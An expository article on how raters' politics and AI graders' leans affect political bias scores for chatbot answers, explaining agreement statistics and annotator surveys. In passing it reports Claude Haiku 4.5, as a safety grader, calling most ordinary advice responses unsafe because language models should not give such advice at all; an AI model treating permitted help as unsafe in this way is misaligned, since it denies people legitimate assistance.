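# Rater ideology and reliability when AI systems grade political bias

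## What a political bias rating is and how a rater's politics can enter it

A political bias rating is a label or score for how far a text favours one political side. People give these ratings, and so do AI models, which often rate the answers of other AI models. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should deport more of the people who entered it illegally. The answer covers what removals cost, which industries depend on migrant labour and what happens to families, then ends with one sentence on the view that a country should enforce its laws. Three raters score the answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias). A liberal gives it 0.15, finding it a fair summary with a thin ending. A conservative gives it 0.50 because the argument most conservatives would lead with comes last and gets a single sentence. An AI grader (a language model instructed to score texts)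 gives it 0.20.

The average of 0.28 is hard to interpret. The conservative rater may score every text harshly, or only texts that favour the left. The 0.50 may also be random variation, and the same rater might give 0.35 on another day. These possibilities call for different remedies, and we can't distinguish between them when each rater scores only one answer, once.

### What raters judge and what the scores are for

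Toxicity labels mark posts as hateful or offensive, and raters' politics can affect them even when the task never mentions bias. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), which reports two online studies with politically diverse participants, found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English, a dialect, as toxic. Stance and slant labels record which side a text takes or favours. Sean Westwood and colleagues, for instance, asked people whether a chatbot's answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. A bias severity rating also records how biased the text is, as on the 0 to 1 scale that an AI grader applies in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Other studies measure how much people agree with a statement. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues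 had 7,434 Americans respond on a five-point scale to statements such as "This AI response is fair".

Developers use toxicity labels to train moderation classifiers, the programs that flag or remove posts, so a political lean in the labels can end up in the classifier. *Annotators with Attitudes* includes a case study of a popular toxicity detector whose ratings reflected only particular beliefs. Developers also use political bias scores to compare chatbots. Anthropic, for example, reported scores of 95% and 96% for two of its Claude models on its own test of impartiality. Since 2025, a score has also been able to help a company sell to the US government.

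That last use goes back to Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It tells agency heads to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not define "neutral", though it does define "language model" and "agency head". Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), its specifications or its evaluations. A vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance pays the decommissioning costs.

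In December, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued guidance to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. An agency that is not satisfied with the minimum paperwork may request more, including the results and methods of a vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example is an evaluation that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. It does not specify who should do the scoring or what score would pass.

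By October 2026, agencies had taken different approaches. The Pentagon issued a memo that called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its own contract clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, which in practice probably means using AI graders. It also gives contractors seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs, so someone has to judge when bias has increased.

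### Why bias has no answer key

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that political bias can't be checked against an agreed reference, the way spelling can be checked against a dictionary. By its account, what looks neutral from one ideological position looks biased from another, and moderate views are political positions too. Even saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The paper concludes that developers can approximate neutrality to varying degrees, but this doesn't settle what should count as zero bias on a severity scale.

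Anthropic has acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, but even these did not score zero for bias on its own rubric.

The obvious zero point for a bias rating is an answer that gives each side equal space, but some raters may consider even that biased. Stray and colleagues built such answers, with one paragraph for each side, and people generally approved of them. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval was 26% lower than for an answer that argued only their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A more detailed rubric is unlikely to help when a rater considers a balanced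 answer biased.

Researchers often handle the problem by treating the majority or average of several human ratings as the correct, or "gold", label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that where people disagree on principle, many items may have no gold label. Checking AI graders against one anyway can lead evaluators to pick a grader that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) similarly notes that variation in human ratings may be error or meaningful signal. For example, the conservative who gave 0.50 may have noticed a real omission that the liberal missed.

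Measuring political bias is still possible. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) points out that social scientists have measured contested concepts, including ideology and media bias, for over fifty years. They had no universally agreed scores to check against, so they defined each concept and then gathered indirect evidence that their instrument tracked it. For bias ratings, some of that evidence must be about the raters.

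### A model of a single score

A simple working model splits each score into four parts:

**score = severity of the text + strictness of the rater + lean of the rater × side of the text + noise**

Severity is how biased the text is. There is no answer key, so severity has to be defined by convention, for example as the average score that a stated population of raters would give. Strictness is a rater's tendency to score all texts higher or lower, whichever side they favour. Side is +1 for a text that favours the right and −1 for a text that favours the left. Lean is how much a rater's harshness depends on side. A rater with a positive lean scores right-favouring texts more harshly than equally biased left-favouring ones, and a rater with a negative lean does the reverse. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same text again.

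Suppose the deportation answer, which favours the left, has a severity of 0.30, and that the raters also score a mirror-image answer that favours the right and is equally biased. With noise set to zero, these invented values reproduce the opening scores:

| Rater | Strictness | Lean | Left-favouring answer | Right-favouring answer | Gap (right minus left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
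| Conservative | +0.05 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| AI grader | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The mirror-image answer lets us separate a rater's lean from their strictness. The liberal's 0.15 on the first answer could equally have come from a lenient rater with no lean. Subtracting one of the rater's two scores from the other cancels the strictness and leaves a gap of exactly twice the lean.

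Strictness alone cannot explain the toxicity results, because conservative annotators gave fewer toxic labels to one kind of post and more to the other. If they were simply more lenient, they would have given fewer to both. The pattern fits a lean, although anti-Black language and a dialect do not map neatly onto "favours the right" and "favours the left".

The model is limited because it gives each rater one lean for all of politics, when a person's lean can vary by issue. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions lined up mainly along a liberal–conservative axis, but views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to it. A rater might have a strong lean on immigration and none on unions. The model can include a separate lean for each issue, but it then needs many more ratings.

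### What averaging removes

The usual remedy for erratic raters is to average ratings from more of them. Averaging reduces noise very effectively, because the standard deviation of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of independent raters. If it is 0.20 for a single rating, it is 0.02 for the average of 100.

Lean does not shrink. Let the same panel score two sets of texts, one favouring the right and one favouring the left, equally biased in truth. With enough raters the noise is negligible, and the averages are:

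- right-favouring texts: severity + average strictness + average lean
- left-favouring texts: severity + average strictness − average lean

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves twice the panel's average lean. A hundred raters like the liberal in the example would report a gap of 0.20 where none exists, and a thousand would report the same gap with more statistical confidence. Using equal numbers of liberals and conservatives does not necessarily fix this. With the leans in the table, an evenly split panel has an average lean of −0.025 and still shows a gap of −0.05. Strictness cancels out only because the same people scored both sets. If different groups scored the right-favouring and left-favouring texts, any difference in their strictness would become part of the measured gap.

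These amounts matter because people compare chatbots on small differences in score. OpenAI's worst-case scores for two of its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, a difference of 0.031. If one chatbot's lapses mostly favour the left and another's mostly favour the right, a grader with a lean of under 0.02 could produce a difference that large on its own.

Running an AI grader many times averages over copies of one rater. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested the effect of this repetition on student essays rather than political texts. Twelve language models scored Portuguese essays, and eleven of them also scored English ones, at least three times each. Repetition made each model's scores stable but no more accurate. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. On the English essays, the gap was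 15 to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% between two trained humans.

A model's strictness also shifted by up to 133 points when its provider updated it. If an agency upgraded its grader, a contractor's bias score could jump even though the contractor had changed nothing. Calibration is a decent remedy for essay grading, where 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. Political bias has no comparable set of human scores that both sides would accept as a standard.

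### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings would be across raters, runs and occasions. Validity is how well they measure what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows standard measurement theory in treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. It also notes that research on AI graders has mostly examined reliability, for instance whether scores stay the same on a second run or with a reworded prompt.

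A rater's lean can fall on either side of this division, depending on who else is on the panel. Ten liberals with the same lean will agree with one another, and ten more would reproduce their scores, so reliability looks excellent even though every average includes the false gap of 0.20. If conservatives replace five of the liberals, the raters start to disagree and reliability drops, but the panel's average is closer to even-handed. Anyone who chooses panels by how well their members agree will therefore tend to choose the one-sided panel.

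A bias rating can also be repeatable because it consistently measures something other than bias. In Stray and colleagues' study, participants answered separate questions about approval, bias and fairness, and their answers correlated strongly. The researchers interpret all of these answers as measures of "ideologically-motivated approval of AI responses". If they are right, a person who reports bias is largely reporting dislike of the response.

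### When an AI grader inherits or amplifies a lean

Testing the common claim that AI graders pick up human political bias requires specifying which humans, such as the liberal annotators in a given study. That group and the AI grader then score the same material in two versions. The versions can be mirror-image texts matched for severity, but it is better to use one text shown with different party cues (information about the party or source behind it). Severity cannot differ when the text is identical, so any change in score comes from the cue or from noise. The group's shift is its average score for the right-favouring or right-labelled version minus its average for the left-favouring or left-labelled one, and the AI grader's shift is calculated the same way from its own scores.

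The AI grader **inherits** the group's lean if it shifts in the same direction as the group, and **amplifies** the lean if it also shifts further. In the table, the AI grader's shift is +0.10 and the liberal's is +0.20, so the grader inherits the liberal's lean at half strength. The conservative's shift is −0.30, in the opposite direction from the grader's.

"Inherit" and "amplify" describe patterns in scores, whatever their cause, so a grader can inherit a group's lean without having trained on that group's labels. A claim of amplification also needs a margin of error for the human raters' shift. A lab can run an AI grader thousands of times and estimate its shift precisely, but an estimate from forty annotators may be little better than a guess. A model that scores everything between 0.1 and 0.3 will show a small shift in raw points even if the lean accounts for most of the variation in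 its scores, so a fair comparison reports the shift both in points and relative to the spread of each rater's scores.

Without matched versions, the subtraction is harder to interpret because the right-favouring texts in a sample may really be more or less biased than the left-favouring ones. Comparing two raters who score the same texts still shows how far apart their leans are, since any true difference in severity affects both raters' scores alike and cancels out. The comparison cannot establish whether either rater has a lean of zero.

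## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

Studies that use several raters usually report how well the raters agree. High agreement does not prove that bias ratings are sound, and it can be badly misleading, because the common agreement statistics cannot reveal a lean that all the raters share. These statistics all start from a table with one row per text and one column per rater, and none of them uses the side that each text favours. They differ in how they handle chance agreement, the distance between scores and differences in strictness between raters.

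### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. In an invented example, two AI graders each label 100 chatbot answers "biased" or "unbiased":

| | Grader B: unbiased | Grader B: biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: unbiased** | 88 | 5 |
| **Grader A: biased** | 5 | 2 |

The graders agree on 90 answers, or 90%. But each of them calls 93 answers unbiased, so they would agree on most answers even if they ignored the texts and handed out labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

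**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each grader assigned labels at random but kept its own label frequencies. Here it is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, which makes kappa (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose the graders agree that 45 answers are unbiased and 45 are biased, and they again disagree on five each way. Agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

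The low kappa in the table reflects a real problem. Of the 12 answers that at least one grader flagged as biased, both graders flagged only two. Someone looking for biased answers would get a very different list from each grader.

Kappa can also be low because the test set contains few biased answers. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows that when two raters make independent errors and are equally accurate on both labels, kappa depends on how common each label is, but percent agreement does not. By Gwet's formula, two graders who are each right 95% of the time have a kappa of 0.81 when half the answers are biased, 0.45 when 5% are and 0.25 when 2% are. Two developers with equally good graders could therefore report very different kappas because one used more provocative prompts.

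### Gwet's AC1

Gwet argues that kappa's chance term is wrong when one label dominates, because raters guess on only some of the items. The alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula and replaces the chance term. With two labels, it is:

**chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)**

Here p is the share of "biased" labels, averaged over the two raters. The chance term is at most 0.5, and it shrinks as the split between the two labels becomes more uneven. In the table, p is 0.07, chance agreement is 0.13 and AC1 is about 0.89. With the 45/45 split, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

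In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94%, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet considers this a paradox because one would expect such raters to be reliable. AC1 for the same data is 0.94. But the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait, so if the purpose was to find people without it, the negative pi is more useful than the high AC1.

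The same weakness matters for bias ratings. If one grader flags seven answers in 100 and another never flags any, they agree on 93% of answers, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.92. This pair has a higher AC1 than the pair in the table, even though one of its graders is useless.

The choice of statistic can also change how agreement is described. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, labeled "moderate" on a standard verbal scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, labeled "substantial". A review of *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale this way, because it was meant for kappa and the two statistics are not comparable.

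Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 also don't show which grader flagged the disputed answers. Suppose grader A flagged all ten of them. A has then flagged 12 answers and B only two, so A is much stricter. Yet percent agreement and AC1 don't change, and kappa rises to 0.26 because chance agreement falls slightly when raters use the labels at different rates.

The three statistics also don't measure the graders' political lean. In the original table, the five answers that only A flagged might all favour the right, and the five that only B flagged might all favour the left. That would be good evidence that the graders lean in different directions, but the statistics would have the same values if the ten disputed flags had fallen at random.

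### Krippendorff's alpha

On a severity scale from 1 to 5, scores of 2 and 3 are closer than scores of 1 and 5. Percent agreement and ordinary kappa count both pairs as plain mismatches. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, describes a statistic that can take the distance into account:

**alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement**

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores that different raters gave to the same text. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the data, whichever texts they belong to. If raters disagree about the same text as much as scores differ in general, alpha is 0.

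The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two ratings. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For an interval scale, where every step is the same size, it is the squared difference between the scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For ranks, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores. This choice affects alpha. In Krippendorff's example, with four observers and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 for unordered labels, 0.815 for ranks and 0.849 for an interval scale.

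Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when no member of a large panel rates every text. Its value depends on the mix of texts, much as kappa's does. For the two graders with 90% agreement, alpha is 0.24 when biased answers are rare and 0.80 when the labels are evenly split.

### Correlation, intraclass correlation and strictness

Suppose rater A scores four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same score, so percent agreement is zero. But they rank the texts in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, because B is one point stricter on every text.

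Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

**correlation = covariance of the two raters' scores / (standard deviation of A's scores × standard deviation of B's scores)**

The correlation between these raters' scores is exactly 1. A constant difference in strictness does not affect it, and neither does a difference in how widely the raters spread their scores.

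The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in a version that includes strictness and a version that leaves it out. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which each score is an overall mean plus a term for the item, a term for the rater and noise. Applied to bias ratings, the items are texts and the rater term is strictness. The two versions are:

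**consistency ICC = text variance / (text variance + noise variance)**

**absolute-agreement ICC = text variance / (text variance + strictness variance + noise variance)**

Text variance is how much the texts differ apart from noise and rater strictness, and strictness variance is how much the raters differ in strictness. For raters A and B, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Interval alpha, which is also affected by differences in strictness, is 0.71. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both ICCs because a clear gap between them suggests that some raters consistently score higher than others.

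The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that, for ratings of attractiveness, consistency is enough to pick out the highest and lowest faces, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. Likewise, consistency may be enough if one panel scores every chatbot and only the ranking matters, but it is not enough if a government agency sets a maximum bias score or if different graders score different chatbots.

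Even the absolute-agreement ICC captures only differences in strictness between raters, not strictness they all share. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every rater's scores changes neither this ICC nor the consistency ICC, so a panel whose members are all one point too harsh gets the same value as a panel without that error.

Both ICCs also depend on how much the texts vary. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the text variance is 1, the consistency ICC is 0.80. If the same raters grade a more uniform set of answers, with a text variance of 0.25, it drops to 0.50, even though they are just as careful.

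Political lean is harder to find in these formulas. Liljequist and colleagues discuss a fuller model with an interaction term, which allows a rater's bias to vary from one item to the next. This term would capture a difference in lean, but the standard formulas combine it with the noise, so raters with opposite leans look like careless raters. If all the raters share a lean, the formulas include its effect in the text variance, as if it were a real difference between the texts.

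### When perfect agreement hides a lean

Four invented answers show how misleading agreement statistics can be. Two favour the left and two favour the right, and each pair has true severities of 2 and 3 on a five-point scale. Three like-minded raters agree on every score, and a fourth rater has the opposite lean.

| Answer | True severity | Each like-minded rater | Opposed rater | Average of one like-minded and the opposed rater |
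|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favouring 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Left-favouring 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Right-favouring 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Right-favouring 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

In the earlier model, every rater here has a strictness of +0.5. The like-minded raters have a lean of +0.5, and the opposed rater has a lean of −0.5.

The three like-minded raters never disagree, so alpha and every other statistic covered so far are 1. Yet they give the left-favouring answers an average score of 2.5 and the right-favouring ones 3.5, a full point apart, although the two sets are equally biased.

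If a panel consists of one like-minded rater and the opposed rater, the two differ by one point on every answer, so observed disagreement is 1. Their eight scores are two 2s, four 3s and two 4s. The average squared difference over all pairs of these scores is 64/56, or about 1.14, which gives an interval alpha of 1 − 1/1.14 = 0.125. Correlation and both ICCs are 0. This panel's reliability is too low by any usual standard, but its average score is 3 for both sides, so the false gap is gone. The average level is still half a point too high because both raters are too strict by that amount on average.

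This works only because the two leans are equal and opposite. Two people who score at random will also have a low alpha, so a low alpha alone is not a sign of political balance.

A shared lean can even raise reliability. Suppose each rater's scores also contain noise with a variance of one third, the same as the variance of the true severities. Even-handed raters would have an ICC of 0.50. The shared lean doubles the variance between texts, so the like-minded raters would have an ICC of 0.67.

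### High percentages, low kappas

Recent studies of AI graders mostly concern answer quality, summaries or safety rather than politics, but they show how these statistics behave on real data. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI graders from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, the graders picked the same answer as human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Every grader's percentage was 34 to 41 points above its kappa.

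Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since the percentage leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, as the 45/45 example shows, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues claim. Their advice to report kappa or alpha beside any percentage is still sound.

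A model's ranking also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench, where the items have objectively correct answers. A good result on either benchmark is weak evidence that a model would grade political bias well.

Human raters show a similar gap. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that human raters had an accuracy of 83% but an alpha of only 0.48. Chance correction isn't the only difference between these figures, because accuracy compares a rater's verdict with the majority of human votes, while alpha compares raters with one another. Still, an AI grader whose alpha against humans is below 0.8 may be failing a standard that the humans don't meet either.

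Safety ratings are a closer parallel to bias ratings, because reasonable raters can disagree about what is safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six AI graders answer six yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether the response was safe and whether it contained warnings. One set of 300 responses concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another 56 concerned more overt dangers, including violence and crime. On whether the English responses were safe, the results were:

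| Responses | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence and other overt harms | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other graders called most of them safe. A single dissenter can have a large effect on alpha. If five graders always said "safe" and a sixth always said "unsafe", ten of the 15 pairs of graders would always agree, so overall agreement would be 67%, but alpha would be about −0.2. A negative alpha may therefore mean that one rater applies a much stricter standard, rather than that all six are guessing.

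Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each grader gave the same verdict in every language. Command-A's verdicts on whether the advice responses were refusals matched across languages 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce these figures. The data contain almost no refusals, so neither figure shows whether the grader would recognise one. A bias grader's alpha would be just as uninformative on a test set with almost no biased answers.

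### Repeated runs of the same grader

Researchers can also run an AI grader several times and measure how well it agrees with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, alpha was lower, between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most repeatable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

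This variation arises because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Turning the randomness off makes the verdicts repeatable but does not improve them. On the summary task, the models' accuracy against human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is within the usual spread between runs. Taking a majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

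Norman and colleagues found much higher repeatability on MT-Bench, with an average of 0.94 for 16 graders, but they set the randomness to its minimum and tested many newer models. The most repeatable grader, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 but was also the most prone to position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a grader without this bias would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from that, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a repeatability of 0.988, was 12.5 points away.

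Like a political lean, position bias can recur on every run without lowering repeatability. Norman and colleagues could detect it because they swapped the order of the answers. Testing with mirror-image texts and swapped party cues can reveal a political lean in the same way.

Repeatability can also stay high after a grader loses much of the information it needs. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score responses five times each on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o had a rubric and a model answer, alpha across the five scores was 0.908, and the average score had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores. Without them, alpha was still 0.896, but the correlation fell to 0.487, a drop that a developer who checked only repeatability would have missed.

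### Internal consistency

Some graders score a text on several criteria and add up the results. Researchers can then ask whether texts that do well on one criterion also do well on the others, which psychologists call internal consistency. It takes only one run and needs no human labels, so it is cheap to report. For yes-or-no criteria the usual coefficient is KR-20, which in its standardised form is:

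**internal consistency = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)**

K is the number of criteria and r is the average correlation between them.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether this coefficient measures the grader. Zhu wrote short science answers that each contained a known selection of points from a ten-item checklist, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points were present. Across 180 answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would have received almost the same mediocre coefficient, because the value came largely from how Zhu built the answers.

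In simulations, Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same coefficient if the answers it graded varied more in quality. The ICC depends on the texts in the same way.

The coefficient also did not reveal the model's errors. The model was far too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered within questions and answers, which brought it back up to 0.52.

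A grader's political lean can raise the internal consistency of a political bias rubric. If a grader were biased against an answer's politics and marked it down for tone, omission and one-sidedness alike, the scores on those criteria would correlate more strongly.

Zhu proposes also computing the coefficient on correct verdicts, or varying the grader or the wording of its instructions. Political bias has no correct verdicts available, so only the second option remains. Generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among texts, raters and other sources, builds on the same idea. Repeating one prompt cannot replace varying the grader or its instructions, because it shows only how much randomness the model adds.

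### What each statistic can certify about a severity rating

A high value supports a different claim for each statistic, and always for the texts and raters in the study:

| Statistic | Effect of a constant difference in strictness | What a high value can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Usually lowers it | The raters mostly gave the same labels, possibly because one label dominates |
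| Cohen's kappa | Usually lowers it, but can raise it slightly | The labels match more often than the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Usually lowers it | The labels mostly match, though the raters may not flag the same texts when bias is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Lowers it on an interval scale | Different raters' scores for one text are close, compared with the spread of all scores |
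| Correlation | None | Two raters' scores rise and fall together |
| Consistency ICC | None | Other raters like these would find similar differences between the texts |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | Lowers it | Other raters like these would give similar scores, including their overall level |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Does not apply to a single grader | The same grader would repeat its scores under the same conditions |
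| Internal consistency | Does not apply to a single grader | The criteria order these texts in similar ways |

The qualification "raters like these" matters most when the raters come from one political group or one family of models. A developer that reports agreement among its own graders, as Anthropic has done, shows that those graders are largely interchangeable, but they could still share a political lean.

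A severity study can make its agreement figures more informative by reporting them separately for liberal pairs, conservative pairs and mixed pairs of raters. If agreement is high within each group and low between them, random error is unlikely to explain the gap. One group could still be stricter than the other on all texts, so the study should also give each group's average score for left-favouring and right-favouring texts.

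## Surveys comparing the labels of liberal and conservative annotators

Most surveys ask annotators for their party or ideology, then compare either the groups' average labels or how well the groups agree. Surveys from 2019 to 2026 found differences between political groups on some tasks and none on others.

### The direction depends on the text

*Annotators with Attitudes* found that liberal and conservative annotators differed in one direction when rating anti-Black posts and in the opposite direction when rating posts in African American English. In its first study, in March and April 2021, 641 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, all rated the same 15 posts. Five posts had anti-Black content, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords, with no overlap between the groups. Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them,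 how offensive it could seem to anyone and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score.

A second study came closer to ordinary data labelling, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. In the table, a positive number means that conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals:

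| Posts | Offensiveness, first study | Racism, first study | Offensiveness, second study | Racism, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 | not significant | not significant |
| African American English | not significant | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Swearwords | +0.17 | not significant | +0.13 (borderline) | +0.20 |

The first study's figures are correlations and the second's are regression coefficients, so their sizes are not comparable. Posts in the second study could also belong to more than one group, which makes its swearword results hard to interpret.

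The differences run in a consistent direction, but the strength of the evidence varies. In the first study, a correlation of −0.44 means that politics accounts for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, compared with under 1% for African American English. The second study found a clear political difference on the dialect but none on anti-Black posts. One reason may be that 173 annotators are too few to reveal a modest difference. Another may be the choice of posts, since the first study's anti-Black posts included "Where is white history month?", which is close to a political opinion that some conservatives share.

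The researchers also measured seven attitudes, and several predicted the labels better than politics did. For anti-Black posts, the strongest predictor of racism ratings was a scale of racist beliefs, which covers views such as whether discrimination against minorities is still a problem in the United States (correlation −0.57). Racism ratings also correlated with belief in the harm of hate speech (+0.53) and support for free offensive speech (−0.47). For swearwords, traditionalism best predicted offensiveness ratings (+0.25).

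Politics and the racist beliefs scale were closely correlated (0.70). The published correlations imply that holding scale scores constant shrinks the correlation between politics and racism ratings of the anti-Black posts from −0.44 to about −0.06, so a liberal and a conservative with the same score would be expected to rate these posts almost alike. Politics is still relevant, because the scale's questions are politically contested and holding the answers constant removes part of what separates the parties. But the result suggests that a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could still give skewed ratings if its conservatives' views on race were atypical of conservatives.

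The case study of a deployed detector is weaker evidence. In October 2021 the researchers scored the 571 posts with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of low scorers, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). When the researchers split annotators by politics instead, they found no significant difference for anti-Black posts or African American English. The only borderline result was for posts with slurs and similar words, where Perspective's scores were closer to liberals' ratings. The researchers call the analysis a pilot, and it doesn't establish that Perspective had a conservative or a liberal lean.

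### A null result from 17,280 annotators

The largest survey seems at first to contradict these findings. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each worker rated 20 comments, and each comment received five ratings. The researchers estimated how each of the workers' traits changed the odds that they would rate a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

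The odds ratio for conservatives compared with liberals was 1.02, which was not significantly different from 1. Independents were slightly more lenient than liberals, with a ratio of 0.90. The differences were much larger for other traits, with ratios of 1.84 for people who considered religion very important compared with those who considered it unimportant, 1.64 for LGBTQ+ people, and 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content.

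This is good evidence that American liberals and conservatives are about equally strict on average, but it provides very little information about lean, because the regression pools random comments of every kind. If conservatives flag more swearing and fewer racial insults, these differences can cancel and leave a ratio near 1. Holding religion constant may also hide part of the political difference, since religious Americans are more often conservative.

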